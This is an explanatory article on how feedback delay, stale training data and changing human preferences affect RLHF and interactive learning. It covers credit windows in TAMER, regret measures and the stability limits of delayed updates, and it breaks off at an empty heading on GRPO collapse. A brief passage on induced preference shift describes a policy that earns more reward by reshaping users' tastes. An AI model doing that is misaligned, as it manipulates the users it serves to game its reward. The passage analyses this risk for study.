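# Feedback delay and changing human preferences in interactive learning

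## The training loop, and where delay and change enter it

Interactive learning is a branch of machine learning in which people judge what a system does and the system adjusts its behaviour to suit. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots and coding assistants and researchers have also applied to robots and video games. Judgements arrive some time after the behaviour they concern, and the people judging change their minds, or hand the job to others, while training goes on. A system can therefore learn quite accurately what people wanted a month ago, when they were judging an earlier version of it. How much harm this does depends on where in the training process the delay or change occurs.

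### One cycle of training

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an output. For an assistant that answers written questions, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible reply. A reward is a number that expresses how good an output is. In a video game, an engineer can use the score as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. RLHF instead uses a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to predict how people would score a reply.

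Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a generic version of the cycle. The policy produces behaviour, which the system stores. The system picks pairs from the store, asks a person which behaviour in each pair is better, and refits the reward model to all the answers so far. Then the policy produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle then repeats. The person need not be present the whole time, and the policy carries on without waiting for answers. This makes the method practical on a large scale, but it also means answers can arrive late.

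Suppose the assistant can answer most questions with either a long reply of about 400 words or a short one of about 100. At the start of a ten-week training run, a long reply is worth a reward of 1.5 to users and a short one 0.5. After week five, users prefer short replies, and the two rewards swap. A few requests, such as explaining a contract clause by clause, need a long reply throughout the run.

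The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}$$

The probability that a user picks the long reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In week one it is $1/(1 + e^{0.5 - 1.5})$, or about 0.73. So even before preferences change, roughly 27 comparisons in 100 favour the reply that users generally like less. After the change, the probability of picking the long reply falls to 0.27.

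To fit a reward model, the system searches for the rewards that would have made the recorded answers most probable. The formula ignores when each answer was given. If the system collects the same number of comparisons every week and pools all ten weeks, the long reply wins half of them, and the best-fitting difference in reward is zero. The reward model then predicts that users do not care about length, which was not true in any week. Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that it assumes stable preferences, as RLHF does.

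The policy update usually includes a brake. A reward model is reliable only for outputs somewhat like those it has seen people judge, and an optimiser with a free hand will find odd outputs that the model overrates. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the one with which the training stage began. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

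where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ and $\beta$ sets the price. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference policy writes long replies 90% of the time, and the reward model has fully caught up with a shift in preference towards short replies. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a long reply are $9 \times e^{-1}$, or about 3.3 to 1, so the assistant still writes long replies 77% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the figure drops to 6%. The penalty can thus preserve outdated behaviour even when the reward model is right. When the reward model is wrong, the penalty limits how far the policy drifts but, as *Controllable AI* (2026) notes, "does not repair a stale or exploitable reward". This is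 one reason for the drift-aware training methods that give older judgements less weight.

The reward model also changes each time the system refits it, so the policy's training target moves even if people's preferences stay the same. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest allowing for this when training the policy, for instance with a learning rate (the size of the step at each update) that does not shrink to zero.

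### Regret, fixed and dynamic

Theorists measure the cost of all this as regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best fixed choice. Write $r_t(a)$ for the reward of choice $a$ at time $t$, and $a_t$ for the choice the learner made. Then

$$\text{Regret} = \max_a \sum_t r_t(a) - \sum_t r_t(a_t), \qquad \text{Dynamic regret} = \sum_t \max_a r_t(a) - \sum_t r_t(a_t)$$

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best choice at each moment. It is never smaller than ordinary regret, and *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) recommends it as the more informative measure when conditions change.

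Regret and dynamic regret can differ widely. If we count one average reply per week, an assistant that writes long replies for all ten weeks earns $5 \times 1.5 + 5 \times 0.5 = 10$. Always writing short replies would also earn 10, so no fixed choice beats it and its regret is zero. But switching to short replies after week five would have earned 15, so its dynamic regret is 5. An assistant that follows its users' feedback perfectly but receives it three weeks late keeps writing long replies in weeks six to eight, which gives it a dynamic regret of 3.

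No algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret if preferences can change without limit. Proofs therefore assume a variation budget, a cap on the total change over the period. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the sum of the distances between the world at each step and the world one step before. If distance means the largest change in any single reward, the variation budget for the assistant's users is exactly 1, whether their preferences change overnight or in five weekly steps of 0.2. The budget is a coarse summary, because those two cases would be quite different for a learner.

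Dynamic regret is also flawed, because it compares the learner with a chooser who knows about every change the moment it happens, and no real learner can match that. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) contains an example in which even an optimal learner's regret keeps growing, at a rate approaching 0.1 per step, however long it runs. High dynamic regret may therefore result from a bad algorithm or merely from an unpredictable environment.

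### Three lags

Delays in the loop range from fractions of a second to months, and one of them does not run on clock time at all.

The shortest delay is human reaction time. When a person watches a robot or a game character and presses a key to approve or disapprove, the key press comes after the action. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) points out that this delay is always present, and that the person may have meant a single moment or a whole sequence of moves. Deciding which past action the feedback refers to is called credit assignment. *Physical Atari* (2026), which describes a robot that plays video games through a camera and a joystick, reports a response time of about 165 milliseconds and compares it to a typical human's. A game running at 60 frames a second advances about ten frames in that time. Because of this delay, TAMER, an early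 method for learning from key presses, had to spread the credit over several recent actions.

Inattention lengthens the feedback delay. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied people who supervise a self-driving system and take the controls when it errs. Some supervisors did not react in time, while others saw the mistake developing and waited to see whether the system would recover. If the supervisor steps in just before the vehicle hits a tree, the system learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road.

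Labels and outcomes arrive with delays of minutes to months. Language-model developers often buy comparisons from specialist companies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical contract in which data arrives in weekly batches for six weeks, with the hope that it visibly improves the model by week four or five. Developers have to book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Data that does not fit directly into the training pipeline tends to become outdated before anyone uses it.

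Feedback from people who are already using a product can come much faster. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on how programmers respond to its edits. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a response usually comes within an hour, and the company can release an updated model about every five hours. They expect the delay before a response to grow as the model takes on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours or less often.

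Prompt feedback can also come too early, because the person has not yet seen what the advice leads to. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again when it detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking. Over two weeks, eight participants recorded 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them. Trust changed, mostly downward (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence with only eight people and six rated qualities. The participants' reasons may be more useful than the p-value. They had checked other sources or gone back over their options. They may have wanted the same things from the chatbot as before, but learned more about what it had given them.

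Staleness is the number of updates the policy has received since it produced the data it is now learning from. In large-scale training, some machines generate replies while others update the policy, so a reply may be several versions old by the time the trainer uses it. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split staleness into the part that builds up while the model is writing a reply and the part that builds up while the finished reply waits in a queue. For example, if version 10 of the policy writes the first half of a reply, version 12 writes the second half, and the trainer uses the reply at version 15, the two halves are five and three updates old, an average of four. Generation accounts for one of those four updates and waiting for the other three. The training system *DORA* (2026) caps the gap between the version that wrote a reply and the version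 that learns from it.

Staleness arises just as readily when a program, rather than a person, marks answers to mathematics problems. A long wait doesn't necessarily make data stale. Cursor's cycle takes hours, yet Jackson and colleagues keep the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy", meaning that it comes from the model being trained, because they wait for the responses before updating the model.

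### Four kinds of change

Suppose the assistant's developers notice in week seven that short replies have begun to win more comparisons. They can't work out why from the comparisons alone. Perhaps many users have moved to phones, or the labelling company has brought in a new team, or the same raters are tired. The assistant may have become accurate enough that its long explanations now read as padding. People may also have learned to skim after months of using it.

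*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates some of these cases by writing the reward as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects a judgement. The next state, $\theta_{t+1}$, may depend on the current one and on the system's action $a_t$. If the action doesn't affect $\theta_{t+1}$, the change would have happened anyway, but if it does, the system helps set the standard by which people will judge it.

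Outside events and new raters change the judgements regardless of what the system does. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists slow cultural drift, the succession of generations and abrupt shifts in circumstances. A change of raters can look the same in the data as people changing their minds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one reader may find an answer detailed while another finds it verbose. Replacing half of a labelling team can therefore shift the average judgement suddenly. The textbook suggests giving raters calibration tasks and auditing their labels from time to time.

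A rater's state can also shift, over an afternoon or over months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue among the influences on a label, and Lambert mentions that raters can shift as they label many examples in a row, though standard practice treats the examples as independent. Over longer periods, people gain experience and revise their goals, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) observes. A developer would want to filter out the effects of fatigue but follow the changes that come with experience.

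Standards can also change because the learner has improved. Zhu and colleagues describe a supervisor who takes control when the errors in a recent stretch of driving add up to more than a threshold. They raised the target threshold as training went on, reasoning that people come to trust a better driver to correct its own small mistakes. A higher threshold also makes the supervisor intervene later, so this change in standard lengthens the delay.

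Induced preference shift is a change in users' preferences that the system itself causes. Training can reward it, unlike other kinds of preference change. If users who skim are easier to please, a policy that turns readers into skimmers will collect more reward, and the optimiser cannot distinguish this from writing better replies.

People's answers can also vary from one occasion to the next without any change in their preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons do reflect stable preferences,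 especially those between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one. This problem is likely to be worst on questions of value, where people most want to know whether attitudes are changing.

### What "coherence over time" means

People who worry about delay and drift often say they want a system to stay coherent as it learns, but "coherent" has no settled definition. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), for example, defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts (variance) rather than from a steady bias in one direction. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a model that was consistently six months out of date would still count as coherent.

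For a system that keeps learning, the idea divides into four properties that researchers can measure separately. Convergence means that the policy gets closer and closer to a fixed behaviour when preferences don't change. Stability is how little the policy changes from one update to the next, and it can be surprisingly poor. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN, a standard algorithm for learning Atari games, a single update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all game states. Most of that change may serve no purpose. Tracking is how closely the policy follows what people want now, and dynamic regret measures it, with the reservation already given.

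Retention means keeping behaviour that people still want, such as the long explanation of a contract. The usual test compares performance on an old task just after training with performance at the end. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) warns that this can make a bad learner look good, because a system that never mastered the task has nothing to forget. Counting only the tasks the system did learn avoids this problem. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls retention "stability".

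These properties conflict. An assistant that never changes is perfectly stable and forgets nothing, but it can't track changes in preferences. One that rewrites its habit after every comparison would pick up the new taste almost at once. But even when preferences are constant, 27 answers in 100 go against the majority, so two successive answers disagree about 39% of the time, and the assistant would switch between long and short replies that often without any change in preferences.

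Retention and tracking also conflict, though less than it first appears. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), tracking present conditions means overwriting earlier estimates, but doing worse on an old problem is a failure only if the lost ability is still useful. When the assistant stops answering a simple question with 400 words, it has forgotten something nobody wants any more. If the same update also cuts the contract explanation to 100 words, the assistant has lost something people still need, and an average score for reply length would show only the improvement.

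## Matching late feedback to the action it judges

Someone who trains an agent by pressing keys always presses a little late. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. In a typical version, the car chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds. If the trainer presses "good" half a second after an action begins, the car has since made three more choices and may already be pushing the other way. An agent that applied the praise to its action at the moment of the key press would then learn to value the wrong push.

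### How TAMER divides the credit

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed TAMER, which several later systems have adapted. A TAMER agent fits a reward model to the trainer's key presses, then takes the action the model predicts the trainer will rate highest. It does not use the game's score or add up future rewards.

This only makes sense under two assumptions, which Knox, Glass and colleagues state in *How humans teach agents*. The first is that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects, so a single press expresses a complete judgement. The second is that the press is delayed only by the time it takes to form the judgement and hit the key. If both hold, the judged action must have happened in the last second or so. Finding it is much easier than the usual problem in reinforcement learning, where a reward at the end of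 a game may be due to any earlier move.

TAMER describes the feedback delay by a probability density $f(x)$, which expresses how likely it is that a press refers to something that happened $x$ seconds ago. Suppose a time step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. Its credit is the area under the density between those two times:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

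The credit is the probability that the trainer meant that step, and the credits of all the steps add up to 1.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, so the probability density is 2.5 per second inside that window and zero outside it. The latest step covers the last 0.15 seconds and gets no credit, because people don't react that fast. The step before it ran from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds ago. Only 0.1 seconds of it falls inside the window, so its credit is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The next two steps back are entirely inside the window and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each.

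Knox and Stone also show a smoother curve, a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If 0.28 is the scale in seconds, the curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, which allows for some slow reactions. They give no credit to actions less than 0.2 seconds old, so the comparison below starts the curve at 0.2 seconds.

| Step began (seconds before the press) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Earlier |
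|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, uniform density | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit, gamma density | 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Under the gamma density, no step gets more than about a fifth of the credit, so the agent learns less about any one action from each press. The uniform density concentrates the credit more, but if a trainer takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the action being judged has already left the window, and all the credit goes to later actions.

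The agent then has to learn from the divided credit. In its simplest form, the reward model describes each step by a list of numbers, its features $\phi_i$, and predicts the feedback as a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi_i$. When a press of value $h$ arrives, the agent averages the features of the recent steps according to their credit, compares the prediction for this average with the actual press, and adjusts the weights:

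$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(h - w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the weights start at zero, $\eta$ is 0.4, the press is worth +1, and each step in the window has its own feature, equal to 1. The predicted feedback for the three credited actions goes up by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, though the trainer meant only one of them. Further presses can correct this, because the action the trainer likes will be in the window whenever praise arrives, while its neighbours will vary. But if the same neighbour is there every time, the learner can't tell the two apart from the data, and the neighbour keeps its share of the praise.

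### What people could train

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games, only one of which needed the window. In Tetris, which did not need it, an action is the final placement of a piece, and the agent makes less than one placement per second. As Knox and colleagues explain, the trainer can judge the last placement while the next piece is falling, so the agent gives that placement all the credit.

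Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. The closest comparable learner cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. TAMER agents learned quickly and then levelled off. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

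Nineteen people each trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car in three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run for practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that learns from the game's own score. They had tuned one version to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-attempt version throughout and the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which it caught up. The agents trained by the five least successful trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

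So people with no special training can teach a fast-moving agent that uses a credit window. It is unclear how much the window contributed, because Knox and Stone didn't test a Mountain Car agent that gave all the credit to its latest action.

### A four-second window

The original TAMER used a linear model, which can't learn much from raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network, and people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen. Each button press was spread evenly over the frames shown 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. At about 20 frames per second, that is about 76 frames, each with a weight of about 0.013.

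Deep TAMER also uses the weights differently. TAMER adjusts its model until the average prediction over the window matches the press. In Deep TAMER, each frame has its own error term,

$$w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

where $w$ is now the frame's credit and $\hat H(s,a)$ is the predicted feedback for action $a$ in situation $s$. This pulls the prediction for every frame in the window towards the value of the press. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 frames, or every 1.25 seconds, so a typical frame falls into the windows of about three presses. If two of them are +1 and one is −1, the best-fitting prediction for that frame alone is one third, whatever the trainer thought of it. The network needs many similar frames, judged on different occasions, to work out which of them the trainer liked.

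This was enough in Bowling, where nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed their trainers' after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. Five other people tried the original TAMER on the same images and got no useful policy. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, so the comparison supports using a neural network but provides little evidence about the window.

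The assumed delays have never been very consistent. The Mountain Car window is 0.4 seconds wide and the Bowling window is 3.8 seconds wide, and Warnell and colleagues cite no measurement of their trainers' delays to support the longer one. Human reaction times can't differ that much between two simple games. The wide window probably works in Bowling because the player has few decisions to make while the ball is rolling, so feedback matched to the wrong frame often does little harm.

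### What happens if the agent ignores the delay

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, replaced the trainer with a program, which let them switch the delay on and off. The agent had to find a goal in an 8 × 8 maze, starting five squares away. The program gave positive feedback for moves that brought the agent closer and negative feedback for the rest. With the delay on, feedback arrived during the same step with probability 0.3, one step later with probability 0.6 and two steps later with probability 0.1. These probabilities would be unknown in a real system, so the agents that corrected for delay treated all three cases as equally likely.

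One agent used the DQN algorithm and learned only from the maze's own reward. Another added the program's feedback to that reward as it came in, without correcting for any delay. The second agent did better when feedback was immediate, but the two performed about equally well when it was late. Arakawa and colleagues show this as learning curves and don't quantify the difference. They write that ignoring the delay can give feedback "totally 'negative' effects", a stronger claim than this comparison supports, since the late feedback only failed to help.

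Delayed feedback can do real harm, though. Suppose the agent is stepping back and forth, one square towards the goal and one square away. With the program's delays, 40% of feedback is immediate or two steps late, so it is credited to the same kind of move as the one it judges. The other 60% is one step late and is credited to the opposite kind. Moves towards the goal then receive average feedback of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and moves away receive +0.2. Because the error is systematic, more feedback won't correct it, and the agent will converge on a preference for walking away from the goal.

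A credit window reduces this error but doesn't always remove it. If the agent spreads each verdict evenly over the last three moves, as Deep TAMER would, the average for good moves rises to about −0.07, which still has the wrong sign. If it uses the true probabilities, the average is +0.04, which has the right sign but is so small that a little noise would hide it. An agent that kept going in one direction for several steps would learn much more easily, because late praise would then fall on another move of the same kind.

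Arakawa and colleagues' method, DQN-TAMER, handled the delay even though its assumed probabilities were wrong. It learns one estimate from the maze's reward and another from the feedback, adds the two when it chooses a move, and gradually reduces the weight of the feedback. Part of its robustness therefore comes from the maze's reward, which is always matched to the right move. Deep TAMER, which learns only from the feedback, did particularly badly when the program gave feedback less often.

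The best figures on the size of the effect come from Zhu and colleagues' work on late takeovers. They used a simulated humanoid body, with a program in place of the human supervisor, and trained the same algorithm on equally large sets of interventions that differed in delay. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. With long delays, the reward was about a fifth lower than with short ones, and attempts ended early roughly three times as often. Mismatched credit can't explain all of this loss, because the algorithm also learns a different lesson from a late takeover, as in the example of the tree.

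### Slowing down, shifting and asking

The simplest alternative to a credit window is to make the agent wait. At two seconds per step, a press that comes half a second late still falls within the step it refers to. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) had 60 people train a virtual dog that moved more slowly when it was uncertain what to do. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs about the best action, which is zero when the agent is certain and grows as its options become more evenly matched. One version of the rule slowed the dog whenever the entropy exceeded 0.1. With two possible actions, the entropy passes 0.1 once the less likely one has a probability above about 2%, so even slight uncertainty slowed the dog. The adaptive dog did better than dogs that moved at a fixed speed. The slow steps gave people time to think and drew more feedback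 where the dog most needed it.

This works in simulations and for robots that can wait. Knox and Stone point out that slowing a simulation can change the character of the task, and that slowing a physical task, such as flying a helicopter, may be impossible.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) kept the agent at full speed and changed how people give feedback. Instead of pressing keys, the trainer continuously moves a mouse pointer up and down a scale. The system shifts the resulting record of approval back by a fixed two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games, so that each moment of play has exactly one rating. If the shift is wrong by 0.3 seconds and the trainer's opinion changes every three seconds, about a tenth of the ratings will be wrong, all close to the moments when the opinion changed. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), ten ratings cover five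 seconds, so the record is coarser than "continuous" suggests, and a one-second shift moves it by two ratings.

Fifty people with no training in the task each guided GUIDE agents for ten minutes. In the maze games, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same algorithm without human feedback, and GUIDE also did much better than an improved version of Deep TAMER. In bowling, the methods performed about equally well. The fixed shift can't be credited with the whole improvement over Deep TAMER, because GUIDE also learns from the game's own reward and Deep TAMER doesn't.

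Zhang and colleagues chose the shifts by trying the games themselves, though they acknowledge that delays vary from person to person. Their results suggest that this variation matters. In the hide-and-seek game, people with quicker reflexes tended to train better agents, and the researchers suspect this was because these people's feedback lined up better with the action.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that instead read feedback from the brain, using electrodes on the scalp. When a person sees a mistake, the brain produces a characteristic signal, with a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. The timing of this signal varies less than that of a key press, so it is easier to tell which action the person is judging. But a classifier has to pick the signal out of a lot of other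 activity and will sometimes get it wrong, which makes it less certain that the person objected at all.

People can also report how late they intervened. Zhu and colleagues asked human supervisors of a simulated car to grade each of their interventions from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent. The system uses these grades to compare stretches of driving. If a supervisor intervened in one stretch but not in another, and was no more tolerant during the second, the first must have contained more error. From many such comparisons, the system learns to estimate how bad each action was, so it doesn't have to treat every action leading up to an intervention as equally bad. When the researchers instead treated all of the last 30 steps before an intervention as bad, the results were poor.

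On a simulated motorway, the car trained with these grades averaged 928 units of distance and crashed or left the road in 34% of its drives. A car trained with an otherwise similar method that ignored the delays averaged 510 units and crashed or left the road in 85%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' grades with rough guesses, the car averaged 706 units and crashed or left the road in 58%, so even a rough estimate of the delay helped. Grading requires extra work from the supervisor, although it can wait until after the drive.

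A system can also request a rating at a moment it chooses, so it can match the rating to the action it asked about. RLHF for language models avoids the matching problem in the same way, since each judgement is stored with the replies it compares. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out to compare how much effort requested and volunteered feedback demand.

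All the methods that estimate a delay assume that feedback refers to a past action, but people sometimes give it in advance. Peng and colleagues cite experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people rewarded an agent to encourage a good action they anticipated. A delay density gives zero probability to an action that hasn't happened yet, so the method credits the reward to whatever the agent did before. Shifting feedback by a fixed delay causes the same error.

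### When the consequences come later

Every method so far requires a trainer who can tell within a few seconds whether an action was good. Knox and Stone note that TAMER might need changes for tasks in which the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. If a robot packs a glass vase badly and the customer opens the box three days later, the customer may complain within a second of seeing the broken vase, but the complaint is still three days behind the action that caused it.

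Widening the window doesn't help, because it divides the credit among too many actions. An agent that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour, so a uniform one-hour window would give each about 0.0014% of the credit. No single delay density fits either, because the delay now depends on which action was at fault. A loose lid may come off within minutes, while thin padding may not matter until a van brakes hard two days later. The robot can't pause until the parcel arrives, and the customer, who never saw the packing, can say how late the complaint is but not which movement caused the damage.

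A trainer watching the packing could press "bad" straight away, and TAMER would match the press to roughly the right movement, but the trainer would be guessing about the padding. When a judgement depends on a late outcome, prompt feedback may be wrong, and by the time the trainer can give accurate feedback, it is too late for a credit window to match it to the action.

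## Learning from the output of an outdated policy

A judgement matched to the right action can still arrive too late. The learner keeps updating the policy in the meantime, and may already have made the correction that the judgement implies. If it makes the same correction again, it overshoots.

### Why delayed corrections overshoot

Suppose the assistant's replies average 300 words and its users want 200. Each update changes the average by half the measured error. With no delay, the average falls to 250, then 225, and soon settles at 200. If each measurement is a few updates old, the average swings above and below the target.

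| Average length after update | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 300 | 213 | 202 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Delay of 2 updates | 300 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 219 | 159 | 200 |
| Delay of 3 updates | 300 | 150 | 75 | 213 | 350 | 244 | 44 |

With a delay of two, the average is exactly right after the second update. But the next correction uses the measurement from when replies still averaged 300 words, so it cuts another 50 words. These swings gradually die out. With a delay of three they grow, and by update 19 the average is down to 22 words.

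Write $e_t$ for the error after update $t$, $D$ for the delay and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The curvature $a$ expresses how steeply the cost of an error rises as the error grows. Then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \eta a\, e_{t-D}$$

and $\eta a$ is the share of the measured error that each update removes, which is 0.5 in the table. To find when the error dies out, try a solution of the form $e_t = z^t$. Substituting it gives

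$$z^{D+1} - z^D + \eta a = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \eta a = z^D(1 - z)$$

The error shrinks if every solution $z$ has a size below 1. As $\eta a$ rises from zero, stability ends when some solution reaches size 1, so that $z = e^{i\omega}$ for some angle $\omega$. Since $\eta a$ is a positive real number, the angle of $z^D(1-z)$ must be zero. The angle of $z^D$ is $D\omega$ and that of $1-z$ is $\omega/2 - \pi/2$, so the smallest angle that works is $\omega = \pi/(2D+1)$. The size of $1-z$ is $2\sin(\omega/2)$, which gives the limit

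$$\eta a < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2D+1)}\right)$$

The largest safe learning rate is 2 with no delay, 1 at a delay of one update, 0.62 at two, 0.45 at three and 0.15 at ten. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, proved the same limit for networks whose layers run on different processors, so updates use slightly old parameters. In their simulation, a learner that removed 20% of the measured error per update diverged quickly at a delay of ten, where the limit is 15%. Training on a 12-dimensional regression problem also began to diverge where the formula predicted.

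A stable learner can still overshoot. It avoids this only if $\eta a$ is at most $D^D/(D+1)^{D+1}$, which is 0.15 at a delay of two updates and 0.035 at a delay of ten. A learner that is ten updates behind and must never overshoot can therefore remove at most 3.5% of the error per update, so it is slow to follow any change in what people want.

### Why language models train on old replies

Some replies take much longer to generate than others. If the trainer waits for the slowest reply in every batch, processors stand idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by generating replies and updating the model at the same time. In tests by Li and colleagues on six processors, this reduced the time per update from 97 seconds to 26.

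*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces learning from an outdated policy's output back to A3C (2016) and IMPALA (2018), two earlier reinforcement learning methods. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to language models trained on human feedback. The most detailed measurements since then come from mathematics problems, because a program can mark the answers.

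Replies can also become stale when a system finishes writing them before it starts learning. The system may collect one large set of replies, split it into many small batches, and update the policy after each batch. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this arrangement for its tests. With 128 batches, the policy has already been updated 127 times when the learner reaches the last one.

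### How GRPO learns from a group of replies

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average of the group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of reply $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

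Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

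An older version of the policy may have written the replies. GRPO allows for this with the importance ratio $\rho_i$, the probability of the reply under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the current policy is twice as likely to write a reply, the reply counts double. The policy then maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

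minus a KL penalty. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a good reply stops pushing the policy once it has become 20% more likely.

The ratio can become very large, although in principle it corrects perfectly for old replies. If a reply has 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and each has become 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole reply is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. Standard GRPO avoids this by computing a separate ratio for each token. But that doesn't correct for how rarely the current policy would have written the earlier part of the reply.

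*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping also fails to limit the ratio when a wrong answer has become more likely. Suppose a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 has become five times as likely. The formula takes the smaller of −2.9 and −0.69, so the answer keeps its full ratio of five, and a few such answers can dominate an update.

### When GRPO collapses

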